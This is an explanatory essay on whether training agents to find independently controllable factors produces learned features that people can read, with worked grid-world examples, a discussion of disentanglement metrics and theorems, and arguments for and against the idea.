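# Do independently controllable factors give features that people can read?

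## What it means for a learned feature to be readable

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a shorter list of numbers that other programs can work with. Engineers used to design such lists by hand. Neural networks now learn them from data, so nobody knows beforehand what any one number stands for. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, proposed giving the numbers meaning by letting the learner act in a world and look for properties of that world that it can change one at a time. A longer paper, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), followed in August of the same year. The hope in both papers was that these properties would be the ones that underlie the data. The 2017 experiments compared learned numbers with known positions on a screen and had no human readers, so they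 did not test whether a person could read the features.

### An agent on a small board

The simplest world in this work is a grid of 12 by 12 pixels with one 2-by-2 square on it. An agent (a program that chooses actions and receives their results) can push the square up, down, left or right. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which consists of the 144 pixel values, but it isn't told where the square is. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each state of the world. For example, "always push right" is a policy, and so is "push right seven times in ten, otherwise up".

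An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into a representation, which is a list of numbers. Each number is a feature, and so is any direction in the space that the numbers span. To train an encoder without labels, researchers commonly pair it with a decoder, a second network trained to rebuild the observation from the list. The pair is called an autoencoder. If *o* is the observation, *f* the encoder and *g* the decoder, training minimizes the reconstruction error ½‖*o* − *g*(*f*(*o*))‖². Because the list is much shorter than the observation, the encoder cannot copy every pixel and has to keep the information that most reduces this error.

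Two numbers are enough to describe this board: the square's column, *x*, and its row, *y*, counted down from the top. These are the factors of variation, the properties of the world whose changes make one observation differ from another. In *State Representation Learning for Control*, a survey of such methods for robotics, Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) count easier interpretation by humans among the advantages of a short list. Two numbers do take less time to look through than 144, but a person may still not know what they mean.

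### Controllable, disentangled, readable

People often confuse three properties when they call features "meaningful". A feature is controllable if the agent has some policy that changes it. A representation is disentangled if each of its features follows one factor of variation, and a single feature can also be called disentangled if it does this. A feature is readable if a person can name it from examples, predict its value for new observations, and use it to say what the model represents. A feature can be controllable without being disentangled, or disentangled without being readable.

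An agent can completely control the feature *x* + *y*, since every push raises or lowers it by one, but the feature is not disentangled because it mixes column and row. Independent control also requires that the agent can change the feature while leaving the others alone, which depends on the actions it has. In their second experiment, Bengio and colleagues added the action "move down and to the right", which raises *x* + *y* by two and leaves *x* − *y* unchanged. For an agent with that action, the diagonal is as good a feature to control as the row.

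Suppose the board has only four columns, and a feature takes the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 as the square stands in columns one to four. The feature is disentangled by any ordinary definition, because it depends only on the column and loses no information about it. A person could memorise the four pairs, but if the board had a hundred columns shuffled in the same way, they could not predict the value for a column they had not been shown. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement* that users can navigate a representation intuitively when a feature rises steadily with its factor, even along a curve. They add that turning a value up or down makes little sense when the factor is a category. Even a feature that rises smoothly may be hard to name, because it may follow a property for which people have no word.

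A feature can be readable even if the agent can't control it. If a lamp in the corner of the board turned on and off by itself, anyone could name the feature that tracked it, but none of the agent's policies would change the feature's value.

### Why reconstruction leaves the axes open

Suppose training has gone perfectly, and the encoder *f* gives (*x*, *y*) while the decoder *g* redraws the board without error. Take any invertible map *T* on pairs of numbers. Replace the encoder by *T*∘*f*, which means "apply *f*, then *T*", and the decoder by *g*∘*T*⁻¹, which undoes *T* before drawing. The new pair gives

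*g*(*T*⁻¹(*T*(*f*(*o*)))) = *g*(*f*(*o*)),

the same picture with the same error. Both papers of 2017 start from this observation.

Let *T* turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new features are *u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *v* = (*y* − *x*)/√2. The decoder gets the old ones back by computing *x* = (*u* − *v*)/√2 and *y* = (*u* + *v*)/√2. For a square that starts in column 6, row 2:

| Position of the square | Straight features (*x*, *y*) | Turned features (*u*, *v*) |
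|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 2 | 5.66, −2.83 |
| After one push right from the start | 7, 2 | 6.36, −3.54 |
| After one push down from the start | 6, 3 | 6.36, −2.12 |

The decoder computes *x* = 8.49/1.41 = 6 and *y* = 2.83/1.41 = 2 from 5.66 and −2.83, and draws the square in the right place. The reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to choose one column of the table over the other. A person would prefer the straight features, because a push to the right changes only one number, from 6 to 7, while in the turned features it raises one number and lowers the other.

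The argument considers only the training objective. Some maps are also harder for a real network to compute than others, and its training procedure may happen to favour straight axes. But *Independently Controllable Factors* reports that, on the grid world, a plain autoencoder reconstructed the board properly without learning *x* and *y* as separate features. This was one small world and one architecture, though straight axes should have been easiest to find in that world.

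In the table, a push changes one feature when the features are straight and two when they are turned. The two papers use this difference to address the problem. Their training objective, selectivity, rewards a policy according to the share of the total change that occurs in its own feature.

### What Locatello and colleagues proved

One could try to fix the axes with statistics alone, without an agent. If the square is equally likely to be anywhere, then *x* and *y* are independent, so knowing the column doesn't help predict the row. The turned features are dependent, because when *u* is at its largest, the square is in the bottom right corner and *v* has to be zero. A method that required independent features would therefore rule out the 45-degree turn. Much of the work on disentanglement took roughly this approach, using variational autoencoders, which encode each observation as a probability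 distribution and can penalise dependence between features.

Requiring features to be statistically independent does not ensure that each one tracks a single factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered a list *z* of two or more independent factors, meaning that their joint density is the product of their separate densities. They proved that there are infinitely many invertible maps *m* for which *m*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, but every entry of *m*(*z*) depends on every entry of *z* (formally, ∂*m*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all *i* and *j*).

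The proof builds such a map, and two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 are enough to illustrate it. The map first replaces each number with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1.00, 0.00). It then rotates the axes by 45 degrees, which gives (0.71, −0.71), and converts these points back to shares, which gives (0.76, 0.24). The same steps send (0.50, 0.50) to itself. So when the first factor alone moves from 0.50 to 0.84, both new numbers change, one up and one down. Yet the new pair is still evenly spread and independent, because a round cloud of bell-curve points looks the same after any rotation.

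A learner that receives only images therefore cannot tell which pair of factors produced them. If its representation disentangles one pair, it entangles the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that this result holds even with infinite data.

The theorem rules out a method that works from samples alone for every possible way of generating data. Locatello and colleagues say plainly that success in practice is still possible. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, provided the method has a built-in preference, which they call an inductive bias, for solutions with that structure, and the data really do have it. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, supply one such bias. They assume that each factor changes the observation in a direction at right angles to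 the others, that all combinations of factor values can occur, and some further smoothness conditions. From this they prove that the factors can be recovered without labels, even when they are statistically dependent. Their example is a ball on a field, whose position can be given by (*x*, *y*) or by distance and angle. On a rectangular field not every distance is possible at every angle, so the condition on combinations favours (*x*, *y*). The turned axes of the small board fail the same condition, because a large *u* forces *v* towards zero. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives related guarantees, also from how factors act on the data rather than from how often their values occur.

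Simon and colleagues' result seems compatible with the impossibility claims, although they present it as a challenge to them, because they add an assumption about the world, as the theorem requires. Their proof recovers the true factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one. Someone still has to work out that feature 3, for example, represents the column, and how its values correspond to column positions.

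The experiments in Locatello and colleagues' paper matter for readability as much as the theorem does. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting, and scored them with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and strength of regularisation together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed. So someone who can read the features from one run has little reason to expect another run with the same method and settings to separate the factors as cleanly. The researchers also could not pick out the good runs without labels. When they chose settings by their results on one data set and score, then tested them on another data set with another score, the choice did at least as well as a random one in 54.9 percent of trials,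 barely better than chance. They also tested whether disentanglement let later learning use fewer examples, and found no reliable gain. They did not test whether it improved interpretability, but suggested this as a promising benefit to investigate.

### Modularity and compactness

To say how disentangled a representation is, one needs scores. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, separate two ideas that the word covers. Modularity is about features: does each feature depend on at most one factor? Compactness is about factors: does one feature, or at most a few, carry each factor? (Other papers call the first "disentanglement" and the second "completeness", which has caused some confusion.)

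Their modularity score uses mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity gives about another. For feature *i*, let *θᵢ* be its information about the factor it tracks best, and *mᵢ* its information about each other factor in turn. With *N* factors, the feature's deviation from perfect modularity is

*δᵢ* = (sum of *mᵢ*² over the other factors) / (*θᵢ*² (*N* − 1)),

and the score of the whole representation is the average of 1 − *δᵢ*. A feature that informs about one factor only gets 1; a feature that informs equally about all of them gets 0.

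If the square is equally likely to be in any cell of a board with four columns and four rows, its column and row each carry two bits of information.

| Representation | Feature | Bits about column | Bits about row | Modularity of the feature | Is the representation compact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight axes | *x* | 2 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| | *y* | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| One feature per direction | rightward position | 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
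| | leftward position | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| | downward position | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| | upward position | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Turned axes | *x* + *y* | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | no |
| | *y* − *x* | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | |
| Cell number, 1 to 16 | 4(*y* − 1) + *x* | 2 | 2 | 0 | yes |

The first experiment of Bengio and colleagues produced a representation with one feature per direction. They rewarded each policy for raising its feature, not merely for changing it, so pushes to the right and pushes to the left needed separate features. Two of the four features tracked the row and two tracked the column. The representation is fully modular but not compact. If every factor appears somewhere, this can only happen when there are more features than factors, because with equal numbers modularity forces one feature per factor.

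Ridgeway and Mozer concede that compactness helps interpretation, but they leave it out of their definition. Their example is the orientation of an object. A single number from 0 to 360 degrees is compact, but it jumps where the circle closes, so the neighbouring orientations 359 and 1 get very different values. The pair (sin *θ*, cos *θ*) has no jump, but a reader who looks at the sine alone and finds 0.5 cannot tell 30 degrees from 150. The left-right pair is a milder case, because each feature is readable without the other. A person only has to notice that the two features describe the same thing from opposite ends, which takes a moment with four features but would be a lot of work with thousands.

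Neither score captures readability, and we can show this without asking anyone. The earlier feature that takes the values 3, 1, 4, 2 across the columns carries two bits about the column and none about the row, so it gets the same two scores as the straight feature *x*. Ridgeway and Mozer also define explicitness, which measures how well a simple classifier recovers each factor value from the representation. Shuffling the columns leaves average explicitness unchanged too, because the classifier still receives the same four evenly spaced values, with different labels.

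A feature can have perfect modularity even if its meaning changes from case to case. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes images of two types of car from every angle, and a feature that equals the viewing angle for one type and minus the angle for the other. The decoder also receives the car's type, so it can undo the change of sign and redraw every image correctly. Because all angles are equally common, the feature by itself carries no information about the type, so its modularity is 1. But someone who learned to read the feature from one type of car would confuse left and right on the other. Szabó and colleagues prove that their training data cannot rule out such a feature, even with labels for which factor differs between two images. In their experiments on several synthetic data sets, it often did not arise.

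Another limit of these scores is that someone has to list the factors before computing them. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that all the measures they review assume a set of independent factors, and that finding useful ones is hard in practice. In pictures of fruit, type and colour are different ideas, but a fruit's colour is good evidence of its type, so a feature that tracked colour perfectly would score lower for also carrying information about type. On the small board, everyone agrees that the factors are column and row, but they might not if the square could only move diagonally.

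The impossibility theorem concerns a learner that receives only separate samples. An agent's observations arrive in order, each depends on the last, and the agent knows which action came in between. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a research group's overview of the subject, treats this dependence, usually a nuisance for training, as a possible way round the theorem. Locatello and colleagues themselves list learning by interaction among the promising settings. On the board, a single push is enough to tell straight axes from turned ones, as long as the pushes run along rows and columns. It remains to be seen whether acting also supplies the missing constraint in less tidy environments and, if it does, whether a person can read the resulting features.

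## The case that control picks out features people can read

The papers on independently controllable factors assume that an agent can change some of the factors behind its observations one at a time. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) assumes that each such factor has a policy and a learnable feature, and that "this policy can yield changes in that feature with minimal changes to other features". The typical case is an object that the agent can push or pick up while everything else stays where it is. A follow-up, *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018), goes further in its introduction and supposes that the agent can control most factors independently of one another. The 2017 paper compares the assumption to a regulariser, a term that researchers add to a training objective to favour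 some solutions over others. The assumption may therefore help in one environment and fail in another.

The 2017 and 2018 papers both illustrate the idea with a light switch, where an agent is in a room and the light is one of the room's factors. A policy turns the light on, and a feature with two values records whether it is on. If the pair works as intended, running the policy changes that feature but not the features for other factors, such as the door and the chairs. A person could then find out what the feature stands for by running the policy and watching the room, though neither paper spells out this step or discusses who should find the features meaningful. A later method, *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), uses a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour.

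### Selectivity

To train such pairs, the researchers needed a number that is high when a policy changes its own feature and little else. They write *s* for the observation before an action *a*, *s*′ for the observation after it, and *fₖ* for feature number *k*. The selectivity of that feature is

sel(*s*, *a*, *k*) = 𝔼[ |*fₖ*(*s*′) − *fₖ*(*s*)| / Σⱼ |*fⱼ*(*s*′) − *fⱼ*(*s*)| ],

where *j* runs over all features, including *k*. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the possible results of the action. Selectivity is 0 if feature *k* stays the same while others change, and 1 if feature *k* is the only one that changes.

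Suppose an encoder has four features and is partway through training. A push to the right takes the features from (0.20, 0.50, −0.10, 0.30) to (0.80, 0.35, −0.05, 0.30). The sizes of the changes are 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.80. The first feature's selectivity is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and the second's is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19.

On the small board, a push to the right gives the column feature a selectivity of 1. Any push changes the two turned features by equal amounts, so each has a selectivity of one half. If the axes are only 10 degrees off, the better feature gets 0.98/(0.98 + 0.17) = 0.85. The score rises as the axes straighten, so training to raise the score can straighten them.

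This form of selectivity does not depend on the order of a feature's values. The shuffled feature from before, with the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 across four columns, also reaches 1, because a push to the right changes it and nothing else. In their first grid experiment, however, the researchers used directed selectivity, which drops the absolute value in the numerator so that a policy has to raise its feature. On a board with four columns, a single push can raise an ordered column feature from three of the columns, but can raise the shuffled feature from only two, because columns one and three have only lower values beside them. Averaged over the board, the ordered feature scores higher. Directed selectivity therefore favours the steady rise that Carbonneau and colleagues consider easy for users to navigate.

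Directed selectivity can also be low for a feature that doesn't mix factors. If one feature follows the rightward position and another the leftward position, a push to the right raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The denominator includes both changes, so the first feature's selectivity is only one half, even though it follows the column perfectly.

### Training features and policies together

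Selectivity is a ratio, so making all the features ten times smaller leaves it unchanged, and a high value does not guarantee that the features contain enough information to redraw the scene. The researchers therefore combine it with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Averaged over observations, the quantity to minimise is

½‖*s* − *g*(*f*(*s*))‖² − λ Σₖ Σₐ *πₖ*(*a*|*s*) sel(*s*, *a*, *k*),

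where *πₖ*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that policy *k* chooses action *a*, and the number λ sets how much selectivity counts. The first term asks the features to capture the main factors of variation, including those outside the agent's control. The second asks for a separate feature for each controllable factor.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take an observation *s* from the environment.
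2. Adjust the encoder and the decoder slightly to reduce the reconstruction error on *s*.
3. For each feature *k*, let policy *k* choose an action, observe the result and compute the selectivity.
4. Adjust the encoder so that this feature's expected selectivity rises.
5. Adjust policy *k* so that actions with above-average selectivity become more likely.

The last step is to use selectivity as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a standard estimate of the direction in which to change the policy, 𝔼[(sel(*s*, *a*, *k*) − *b*(*s*)) ∇log *πₖ*(*a*|*s*)], where *b*(*s*) is a baseline such as the mean reward. For the policy that pushes right seven times in ten and otherwise up, suppose the feature's selectivity is 0.75 for pushing right and 0.10 for pushing up. The mean is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.555. Pushing right is 0.195 above the mean and pushing up is 0.455 below it, so the update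 makes pushing right more likely. The mean approaches 0.75 as the probability of pushing right approaches 1.

Bengio and colleagues used the logarithm of selectivity in their first version of the objective, which penalizes poor choices more heavily. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.29 and that of 0.10 is −2.30, so even an occasional push up would lower this policy's score sharply.

In this loop, training moves each policy toward the action that best isolates its feature, and changes the encoder so that the action isolates the feature better. The learner's only information about the board's columns and rows comes from the agent's pushes, which run along them.

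### From a numbered list to proposed changes

A numbered list of features suits a board that always has the same objects on it. Rooms contain different objects, and a list of every object that might turn up would be enormous. *Independently Controllable Factors* therefore replaces the number *k* with a vector *φ*, which a network computes from the current representation *h* = *f*(*s*) and random noise *z*. Different draws of *z* can yield different things to change in the same room. The researchers call *φ*(*h*, *z*) a distributed representation for the "name" of a factor, with a policy and a value attached. This "name" is a list of numbers that goes into the policy network, so a person still has to find a word for it.

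The numbered version is a special case. If *φ* has a 1 in position *k* and zeros elsewhere, multiplying it with the list of absolute changes |*h*′ − *h*| picks out the change in feature *k*. In most of their experiments, though, the researchers scored the match between *φ* and the actual change with a Gaussian kernel,

*A* = exp(−‖*h*′ − *h* − *φ*‖² / 2*σ*²),

which is 1 when the change equals *φ* and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The vector *φ* thus becomes a proposed change in the representation, and its policy has to bring that change about. The 2017 version divides this score by the average score that other proposals would get for the same change. Thomas and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio:

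𝒮(*h*, *φ*) = 𝔼[ log ( *A*(*h*′, *h*, *φ*) / 𝔼_φ′[*A*(*h*′, *h*, *φ*′)] ) ].

Suppose the network proposes (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, and the policies carry out each proposal exactly. With *σ* = 1, the change (1, 0) scores 1 against its own proposal, 0.14 against the opposite one and 0.37 against each of the other two. The average of these four scores is 0.47. The ratio of the first score to this average is 2.14, whose logarithm to base 2 is 1.10. With a narrower kernel, *σ* = 0.5, the result rises to 1.95 because the proposals overlap less.

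These values are in bits, and the mutual information between the proposal and its outcome is exactly two bits here, because the outcome reveals which of four equally likely proposals the agent chose. Thomas and colleagues show that, in general, the average of 𝒮 is a lower bound on the information that *φ* carries about the next representation *h*′, given *h*. They use a formula by Donsker and Varadhan that expresses the difference between two probability distributions as the highest value that any scoring function can reach. The kernel *A* is one such function, so its value cannot exceed that maximum. The objective summed along a sequence of choices is also a lower bound on directed information, which they describe as a measure of the causal effect of *φ* on *h*.

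A high value means that different proposals have distinguishable outcomes, which is useful to a reader. But maximising mutual information does not align features with individual coordinates, because mutual information stays the same under any invertible change of *h*′, including a 45-degree rotation. The Gaussian kernel does not align them either, because rotating the representation and the proposals together preserves every distance. The numbered version rewarded a change in a single coordinate. In this version, any pressure towards such changes comes from the design of the network that produces *φ*.

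### What the experiments showed

The researchers also repeated the first experiment, with the square on the 12-by-12 grid, but gave each of the agent's actions a probability *p* of having no effect or being replaced by a random one. The method still recovered both coordinates in both directions with *p* as high as 0.5, using the same network and a smaller learning rate. At least on a board with one object, then, the method can learn a feature even when half the attempts to control it go wrong.

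The second experiment, by Bengio and colleagues, had eight actions. Two moved the square down, one moved it down and to the right, and two others raised or lowered its colour value. Each policy quickly settled on one action, and each feature became highly selective for one action. The two identical "down" actions had the same selectivity, so the policy for the "down" feature could use either. This suggests that a duplicate control need not produce a duplicate feature. The plots cover only one randomly chosen state, so they do not show whether the features kept their meaning in other states.

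A third experiment tested selectivity without reconstruction error. Two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset replaced the square. The agent could move each digit in four directions, for eight actions in total. One digit was always odd and the other always even, so that an encoder could tell them apart. The researchers plotted each feature against the four true coordinates and found that each coordinate had at least one feature that followed it almost linearly. For example, one feature rose with the first digit's horizontal position, and another fell as the second digit's vertical position rose. Training took longer than with the reconstruction error, but selectivity alone was enough to find the coordinates.

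The researchers tested the vector version in MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games, but did not try to solve the games. The agent is a red circle on a 64-by-64-pixel screen with orange blocks that it cannot enter. Besides the usual four moves, it had a redundant "up" and a combined "down+left". The representation had only two numbers, so the researchers could plot it directly. They sampled 1,000 changes in the representation and found four clusters, one for each basic direction. Both "up" actions fell in the same cluster, and "down+left" did not form a significant cluster of its own. The researchers' explanation is that the features for "down" and "left" already account for the combined move. A plot of the encoded positions clearly showed the grid of the maze, with a gap where an orange block was.

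The result on "down+left" is encouraging for someone who wants to read features. People also tend to describe that move as a combination of two others, and the learner came to represent it that way even though its list of actions treated all six as equals. But the separate features are directions in the plot and may not be the two numbers themselves. According to the 2017 paper, the changes lie at the corners of a hypercube, which for two numbers is a square. A move and its reverse must then lie at opposite corners, so column and row run along the diagonals. If so, each number mixes column and row, as in the turned features of the small board, and a reader has to look along the directions that *φ* supplies. According to the 2018 appendix, the agent could choose only actions that the environment allowed, and could not choose to do nothing, to keep the figure clear.

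The researchers also used the MazeBase representation to predict the result of a move. They added the typical change for that move to the current representation and used the decoder to draw the result. They could also break down the difference between a starting position and a goal into a set of moves. Both uses depend on a move having nearly the same effect on the representation wherever the agent stands. This regularity would also help a person predict a feature's value in a new position.

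In the last set of experiments, each *φ* stood for a three-step policy. Thomas and colleagues trained an additional network that took *h* and *φ* as inputs and predicted the representation after those three steps, and a decoder turned the predictions into pictures. In the example they show, the prediction matches the position the agent reached. They report that the factors separated into several types of variation but that some of them collapsed, so the network did not cover the full range of possible changes.

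The appendix describes a longer run in a 4-by-4 maze with a switch. The researchers interpret one *φ* as "move two positions down, then keep toggling the switch". At the fourth step a random action moved the agent up and off the switch, and the policy moved it back down and resumed toggling. Of all the experiments, this comes closest to a person reading a learned *φ*, because the researchers looked at what it did and put it into words. But they had built or chosen the maze, so they already knew to look for a switch. They also named a plan that involves two factors, the agent's position and the state of the switch.

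Sawada (2018), in *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, provides a separate check on the numbered version. He mainly aimed to add a second network for objects the agent cannot control, but he also measured how well the first network's features followed the controllable object. In one of his two simulated worlds, the correlations were as follows.

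| Coordinate of the object | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0.892 | −0.838 | −0.029 | 0.133 |
| Vertical | 0.025 | −0.042 | −0.853 | 0.880 |

The original method, without the second network, gave values within 0.005 of these. In the other world, the strong correlations were all at least 0.97 in absolute value. The features again came in opposite pairs, two for each coordinate, in environments that Sawada had set up himself, where obstacles moved at random.

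Like the 2017 papers, Thomas and colleagues and Sawada compare features with known coordinates and do not report asking people to name a feature or predict its value. The plots support part of what readability requires, because if a feature rises almost linearly with horizontal position, someone who has worked out what it means can predict its value in a new place. The plots don't show whether people would work out the meaning without seeing the true coordinate next to the feature.

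### Why people might understand the result

Each controllable feature has a policy that can demonstrate it. Someone who wants to know what feature 3 stands for can run policy 3 from several starting positions and watch the screen. If the square moves right each time and keeps its row and colour, the feature is easy to name. A plain autoencoder has no such policies, so a reader has to compare observations where a feature's value is high with those where it is low, and guess which of the many differences matters.

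This fits Lesort and colleagues' definition of interpretability for representations learned for control. They say a person should be able to link a change in the representation to a change in the environment, and know why the representation was sensitive to it. For a selective feature, a person can see the change from the policy and the reason for it from the training objective. They expect this kind of learning to improve people's understanding of algorithms, but they offer no study of readers to support this. They also warn that selectivity works as a measure of disentanglement mainly when the actions are known to be independent.

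Sawada makes the connection most directly. He argues that each neuron in the trained encoder responds to one action and that humans can interpret the actions, so the neurons are independently interpretable. On a grid, the actions are easy to interpret because the programmer has already named them "left", "right", "up" and "down", and each feature in effect takes the name of its action. The argument is much less convincing when the actions have no such names.

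A more general reason is that if people form many of their concepts by handling things, an agent that learns in a similar way might form some of the same ones. *Independently Controllable Factors* cites work in psychology on the need to experiment in order to discover causal relationships, and suggests that people are attracted to objects when they don't yet know whether or how they can control them. Lesort and colleagues cite research on infants, who expect objects to persist and hold together before they rely on colour or texture. An agent that pushes things would also first discover objects that move as one piece. However, the papers use this research to justify learning by experiment. They do not test the analogy that learning in a similar way leads to shared concepts, and a child's body, senses and interests differ from those of an agent on a grid.

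Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of all three papers on controllable factors, makes a separate argument that starts from language. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) describes an agent whose full representation is very large. At any moment, an attention mechanism selects a few elements of it to form what Bengio calls the conscious state, which is the information available for report and reasoning. Together, the selected elements should make a statement that is true, highly probable or useful for a decision. For example, an agent might predict that a pile of blocks will fall off a table without predicting where each block will land.

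Such a statement resembles a sentence, which also involves only a few concepts. Bengio therefore proposes training the agent so that a simple transformation turns its conscious state into a sentence, possibly one that a human teacher utters. He expects this to make individual dimensions of the representation more likely to match concepts that people express in a word or short phrase. He also links the proposal to the demand for explanations from neural networks, since such an agent could more easily describe its state in words. The paper lists independently controllable factors among the training objectives that could be combined with this one, but it reports no experiments. Training an agent for selectivity alone does not include the constraint that links its representation to language.

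Goyal and Bengio (2020) give a later and longer version of the argument in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. They assume that people can generally put into words the high-level variables they manipulate consciously. Their evidence is that people reveal what they are consciously thinking by reporting it, often in language. Many words refer to agents that make things happen, to objects that agents control, or to actions and their properties, so the variables with names are often also causal variables. Because an action happens at one time and place, it can directly affect only very few high-level variables, and its other effects follow from those. Selectivity favors changes of this kind, confined to one feature at a time.

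Goyal and Bengio find further evidence in language. People can often explain a change in their surroundings in a single sentence, and they invent a new word when existing ones don't explain it simply. This would be surprising if most changes involved many of the variables that people have names for. Goyal and Bengio also suggest that watching may not be enough to learn the causal structure that humans understand, and that a learner may need an environment it can act in.

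Together, these claims make a plausible argument that people can put controllable features into words. An action changes few high-level variables, a selective feature isolates one of them, and people usually have a name for variables of that sort. The last step is the weakest, because Goyal and Bengio argue that the things people name are often causal, whereas this argument needs the converse, that the things an agent can control usually have names. They also qualify their own claim, noting that languages differ in what they express with one word, that words convey uncertainty and continuous values poorly, and that much of what a brain knows, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to put into words. People can also name low-level features like pixels and L-shaped edges, so a named variable is not necessarily high-level.

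The idea that actions help produce interpretable features has outlasted the original method. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) seek disentanglement for the sake of interpretability. They describe actions as key to achieving it and give conditions under which they can prove disentanglement.

### The researchers' own reservations

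Thomas and colleagues call their learning algorithm unstable. It has several parts, each with settings to tune. Policies that should keep some variety often settle too early on a single action, and the network that proposes changes often produces fewer kinds of change than the researchers want. This second failure, called mode collapse, is easy for a reader to miss. If the network never proposes switching on the light, its other proposals may all be easy to understand, and the list won't show that this one is missing.

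They also suspect that the independence assumption is too strict. In the maze with the switch, the agent has to move to reach the switch, so a short policy that toggles it also changes the agent's position. With a longer policy, the agent could walk back to its starting point afterwards. Selectivity compares only the beginning with the end, so the switch would then be the only thing that had changed. But the agent would have to discover this return trip, and some factors may not allow an equivalent, because changing them always changes something else permanently.

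The problem both 2017 papers discuss at most length arises in worlds where the set of objects varies. If a world always contains one red circle and one green rectangle, feature 1 can stand for the circle's position and feature 2 for the rectangle's. When the number and types of objects change from scene to scene, it is no longer clear which object feature 1 refers to. Neuroscientists call a related difficulty the binding problem. A scene with a red circle and a blue square activates detectors for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a scene with a red square and a blue circle. Even if each detector were perfectly readable, a person who read all four would not know which scene the agent was looking at.

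The MNIST experiment avoided this difficulty because one digit was always odd and the other always even. In general, the agent needs a way to refer to a particular object, so that a policy and a feature concern the same property of the same object. The vector *φ*(*h*, *z*) is an attempt at this, since the network computes it anew from each scene, but the researchers concede that a fundamental problem of representation remains. A person reading the features would also need to know which object in the current scene each *φ* refers to.

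## The case that control picks out the agent's features, not the reader's

On the small board, training for selectivity aligned the learned features with the columns and rows because every push ran along one or the other. People also describe places on a grid by column and row, so they could read the features that suited the agent. But the researchers had chosen the agent's actions. Control depends on the agent's body, its actions and the time it has, and the person reading the features has a different body, a language and their own reasons for looking. When controllable features are also readable, the choice of actions may be the reason. Researchers could test this by changing the agent's actions and keeping everything a person sees the same.

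### The same board with diagonal moves

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose two agents use the same board, with *x* for the column and *y* for the row as before. The straight agent can push the square right, left, down or up. The diagonal agent can push it down and to the right, adding (1, 1) to its position, or up and to the right, adding (1, −1), and can reverse either push. A push against the edge does nothing.

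Each episode starts in a random cell, and both agents then push at random. Every push has an equally likely reverse, so all cells stay equally likely at every step, and the two agents collect the same images in the same proportions. The random start is necessary because a diagonal push changes *x* + *y* by two or not at all, so from a fixed start, diagonal pushes would never reach about half the cells. An autoencoder receives only the images, so it cannot distinguish the two agents.

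Selectivity, the share of the total change that falls on one feature, does distinguish them. For the straight agent, *x* and *y* can score 1, while *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* score 1/2 each. When the diagonal agent pushes down and to the right, *x* and *y* both change by one and score 1/2 each, while *x* + *y* changes by two and scores 1 because *x* − *y* stays the same. The push up and to the right does the same for *x* − *y*. Training therefore favours column and row for the straight agent and the two diagonals for the diagonal agent, although a person would see the same pictures in both cases.

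A person could learn to read the diagonals, and chess players do talk about them. But players name a square by its column and row even when a bishop, which moves only diagonally, is standing on it, because they need one set of names for all the pieces and for talking to each other.

Many agents have both simple and combined moves. In the MazeBase experiment of *Independently Controllable Factors*, one of the agent's six moves was the combined "down+left", which got no significant cluster of its own. The numbered version of selectivity would not have guaranteed this. Suppose the two features are *x* and *x* + *y*, where *x* is the column and *y* is the row. "Down+left" changes only *x*, and "down" changes only *x* + *y*, so both features can reach a selectivity of 1, just as column and row can. Five of the six moves change only one feature when the features are column and row, compared with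 four when they are *x* and *x* + *y*. Selectivity doesn't measure this difference, because each feature needs only one good policy.

### When policies take several steps

A policy can also run for several steps. Thomas and colleagues score only the net change from start to end, which would let an agent toggle a switch and walk back. But it also lets each agent imitate the other's moves.

| Agent | Policy | Net change in (*x*, *y*) | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | *x* − *y* |
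|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | right | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight | down | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight | right, then down | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight | right, then up | (1, −1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal | down-right | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal | up-right | (1, −1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
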